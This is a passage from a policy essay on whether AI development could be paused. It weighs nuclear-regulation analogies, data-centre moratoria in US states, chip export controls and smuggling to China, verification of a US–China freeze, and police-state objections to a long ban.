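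Companies have started to discuss other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what that stage adds, while a compute threshold counts at least some of it.

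### Whether efficiency would keep improving

The sixfold figure comes from years in which companies were investing heavily in AI. If Heninger is right that progress would slow once money and talent left, a cap would delay new abilities for much longer. If efficiency only doubled each year, a cap of 10^25 would delay an ability that requires 10^26 by more than three years. With gains of 20% a year, the delay would exceed twelve years.

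But a cap on training would not necessarily drive away investment. AI companies could keep selling their existing models, and methods that reduced the computing power needed for training would become more valuable, since they would be the only legal way to build a better model. Researchers can also test many ideas in experiments too small to reach any threshold. The slowdown Heninger expects is more plausible if the rules make the whole business unprofitable, as nuclear regulation did for new plants.

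*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026, not the Matthew Barnett who disagreed with Heninger) describes three ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. First, AI methods could improve. Second, chips could spread, and a regulator who starts late may find that too many people already own enough of them. Third, someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model, which no control of later training runs could undo. Nobody knows enough about AI development to say when it will be too late, so Barnett recommends cheap measures now that would keep open the option of restraining AI later.

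The NRC could tighten its rules after the Three Mile Island accident because it knew where every reactor was. AI chips can be moved, so a government that waits for an AI accident may have to find them before it can regulate them. Controls on chips may therefore need to be in place before an accident happens.

### Data centres and the fight over where to build them

Large data centres are the part of AI most like a reactor. They cost billions of dollars, are fixed in place, and need local permits and a grid connection. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest one operating, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power, close to the output of a large reactor. Neighbours have begun to oppose data centres, mostly over electricity, water and pollution, much as people once opposed nuclear plants.

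Maine nearly imposed the first statewide pause on large data centres. In April 2026 its legislature voted to stop state agencies and towns from approving data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill and needed jobs (AP, *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor*, 2026). The bill had passed the House by 79 votes to 62, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

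At least a dozen states had considered similar bills by then, but none outside Maine had passed even one legislative chamber. Labour unions and electric utilities opposed the bills alongside the technology companies. Opponents of data centres began to shift to narrower rules. The Uptime Institute (2026) counted hundreds of bills in more than 25 states, on matters such as electricity costs and environmental protection, and expected few of them to become law.

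New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order halting new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects. The pause lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). At the time, more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Some legislators found the order too weak, and by early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

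*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that other governors and legislatures hesitated to follow New York, but that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data-centre construction. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which amounts to a moratorium without a new law (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). In October a state senator in Virginia, long the hub of the American data-centre industry, proposed a three-year pause.

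These pauses could raise costs, as delays did for nuclear utilities. A company that has borrowed for a site owes interest while it waits, and any chips it already has lose value as better ones appear. But it can send those chips to another state, and a data centre in Texas can train a model for users in New York. The owners of the Shoreham nuclear plant could not move their reactor when Long Island residents turned against it. Local opposition would therefore have to spread to most of the places with enough spare power before it stopped the industry from building, and existing data centres could keep training models in the meantime.

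The size limits in these measures also reflect worries about the grid. New York would still let a company build a 42-megawatt data centre, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three months on the assumptions in the table above.

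## Whether a freeze would hold between the United States and China

Other countries kept building nuclear plants after American construction stalled. China had three working power reactors in 2000 and 57 at the end of 2024, with nearly 30 more under construction. Its government approved at least ten new ones every year from 2022 to 2025. South Korea kept building at home and also built four reactors for the United Arab Emirates, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024. If the United States alone froze AI by banning the training of more capable models, China might likewise keep training them.

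Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that American rules slowed invention abroad. China's experimental molten salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat and follows a 7-megawatt one that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 1965 to 1969. Another Chinese reactor, which uses balls of fuel and began generating power in 2021, has a design derived from a German reactor that started up in 1967.

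Heninger counts basic reactor types, which hides some progress. In the 1990s and 2000s, the American company Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a reactor that can cool itself after an accident without pumps. The first one began running in China in 2018. Invention may also have slowed for reasons other than American rules. France, for example, built a large fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, and closed it in the 1990s after high costs and repeated faults.

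### Why AI might carry on elsewhere

When a rival stops, a country has more reason to continue developing AI than to continue building reactors. Reactors supply electricity, which a country could also get from coal or gas, whereas leading in AI may bring much faster growth and stronger armed forces. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett compares this to tax havens. Most governments would collect more tax if no country undercut the others, but havens survive because each one profits from undercutting them. Barnett expects a country that developed AI alone to gain far more than any tax haven does.

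China is also close behind, with Moonshot's best open-weight model trailing the best closed models by only about three months. Researchers could also move abroad or work remotely for a foreign company. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth, which they define as world output rising to more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They expect governments that see AI as a matter of national security to cooperate imperfectly, and falling training costs to make any ban harder to enforce. They think nuclear arms control is a better guide to AI than nuclear energy is. Governments cooperate on arms control, but nuclear weapons have still spread.

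Their historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country, and workers left anyway. Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

However, Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do most human work and ask whether rules could hold back its economic effects for several decades, not whether AI could stall for ten years. They accept that rules might delay those effects, and that governments could probably police training runs above about 10^27 FLOP for some time. England also kept using its own machines, so its failure is better evidence about export controls than about a freeze.

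Heninger draws a more hopeful lesson from arms control. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and nobody has tested a bigger bomb than the one the Soviet Union set off in 1961. He thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop others from copying it afterwards. He also claims that centres of innovation rarely move, and cites the Covid pandemic as evidence. Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines worked less well. Heninger thinks this is because the best medical research is still done in the West.

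China already has a cluster of strong AI developers, so AI development would not have to move there from the United States. An American freeze would slow these developers only to the extent that they depend on American chips, models and research. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has tested how much Chinese developers depend on those chips.

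### What export controls have done

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad until the US Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

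The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, that many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in three months, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. Linked data centres count as one, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, which would be enough for experiments but not for one large training run.

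Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's effect is not yet visible. The best available forecast is in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Its unnamed sources said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

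Chinese companies also get chips through smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 30,000 H100s for three months, so even a fraction of those 140,000 chips would matter if one developer held them. The new rule is meant to close some of the smuggling routes by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American-owned.

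China could also get around the export controls by making its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best Nvidia chip China may buy under licence, while the country develops its own. He thinks the Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his estimate is hardly neutral. But China's chip makers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and must print advanced circuits with older equipment at greater cost. The low orders may also be deliberate. In 2025 Beijing helped Chinese suppliers by discouraging companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.

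After four years of controls, China's developers are short of chips but still only months behind. Nobody knows how close they would be without the controls. Suppose a Chinese developer is three months behind an American one, and losing access to chips halves its speed. The American company's lead grows by six months every year it keeps working, but if it stops, the Chinese company catches up in six months. Export controls can help the United States stay ahead, but they would not hold China back for long if the United States froze its own development.

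The Chinese developer might slow down further after catching up, because it would have no stronger American model to distil and fewer American research papers to read. Heninger's argument about invention is most persuasive here. American companies have never stopped, so there is no evidence of how much slower Chinese progress would be.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that other countries could write for themselves. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. Most companies sold weakened versions abroad. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans 128-bit keys and foreigners 40-bit ones. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used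 idle machines to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

Strong encryption spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon circulated abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Because the controls did not cover printed books, PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

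The controls did affect ordinary users, who generally accepted whatever encryption came with their browser. In 2015, researchers found that some websites still supported the weak keys and could be tricked into using one.

Foreigners could easily supply encryption, because a good programmer could write it on an ordinary computer from published mathematics. Published model weights spread just as easily. But a rival that wants to train its own frontier model needs thousands of chips, so the failure of the encryption controls does not mean chip controls must fail too. American policy now reflects this difference, since the November rule keeps the controls on chips and, as Morrison Foerster notes, abolishes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025.

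### What a joint freeze would have to verify

If both countries stopped, and each could check that the other had, neither would have to worry about the other catching up. Each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, including smuggled and domestically made ones. Inspectors would also have to find out whether those chips were training a new model or running an old one, and whether an army or intelligence agency had an undeclared data centre. The two countries would also have to decide what to do about small experiments, since these need few chips and make later training cheaper.

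In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) doubts that a freeze would work. His main reason, which also weakens the comparison with uranium, is that nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. He gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, trained on rented chips.

That example is well short of frontier AI, which uses buildings large enough to find. But Koonin is right that finding them is not enough, so inspectors would have to go inside.

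Rival powers have accepted such inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories for 13 years. But inspecting a data centre could threaten its customers' privacy, a problem that missile factories didn't pose.

Koonin's other main objection is that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Governments have repeatedly missed the climate targets they agreed to, and breaking an AI treaty could bring a military advantage as well as an economic one. He also thinks compliance would be uneven, because outsiders could see whether a democracy with open research and independent courts was complying, but an authoritarian state could cheat in secret.

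The history of arms control suggests that a freeze is much more likely to hold when each side can detect cheating. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the three countries could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly kept developing them.

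A freeze would be in both governments' interest if they came to fear their own AI systems more than each other's. Koonin describes a separate Hoover paper in which the historian Niall Ferguson considers the race dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente based on AI arms control. Neither government has so far acted on that view.

### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

A treaty between two countries could also fail if others eventually became able to train the same models. Barnett bases his argument for this on the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 10^24 over thirty years. If AI methods ever became as efficient as the brain, training a human-level system would take about that much compute, which cost around $1 million in 2023. On the earlier assumptions, it would take 320 H100s three months.

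Barnett argues that restricting chips would not prevent this for long. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Stopping better training methods would be harder, because researchers find many of them in small experiments and publish them online. Governments would have to monitor that research and suppress what most people regard as free speech. This is why he warns of a global police state, though he calls the conclusion uncertain.

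Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom Heninger quotes, worries that the world government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose considers such tyranny a catastrophe comparable to the one the ban is meant to prevent.

Heninger replies that governments already regulate many dangerous goods without a police state, and that only a few companies can make advanced chips. He also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary institutions, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. One that even the elite no longer believed in would collapse, however much force it had. He admits that his fifty-year examples are weak evidence about a thousand-year ban.

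Barnett's estimate of a decade is probably too short, because a ban severe enough to multiply the price of chips would also reduce spending on improving them. AI may also never reach the efficiency he estimates for the brain. But one of Heninger's replies is less convincing now than it was in 2023. He argued then that politicians had little reason to believe grand promises about AI, which sounded like the hype around any other technology, but the American and Chinese governments now both treat leadership in AI as a national priority.

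The police-state objection is weak against a freeze of five or ten years. Few countries could train a frontier model in that time without chips from the existing suppliers, so an agreement between the United States, China and the suppliers' governments might be enough to maintain it. The objection becomes more serious over several decades, as training gets cheaper.

### US–China talks in late 2026

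The two governments are discussing AI risks but have not agreed to limit development. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

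Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access took effect. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They agreed that a human should be involved before AI launches any major military operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement covers military use of AI, so both countries can keep training stronger models without breaking it.

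The American government has little power to carry out a freeze at home, even if it wanted one. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and, as Koonin points out, expressly may not be read as authorising mandatory licences. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where the main unfinished business is tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.
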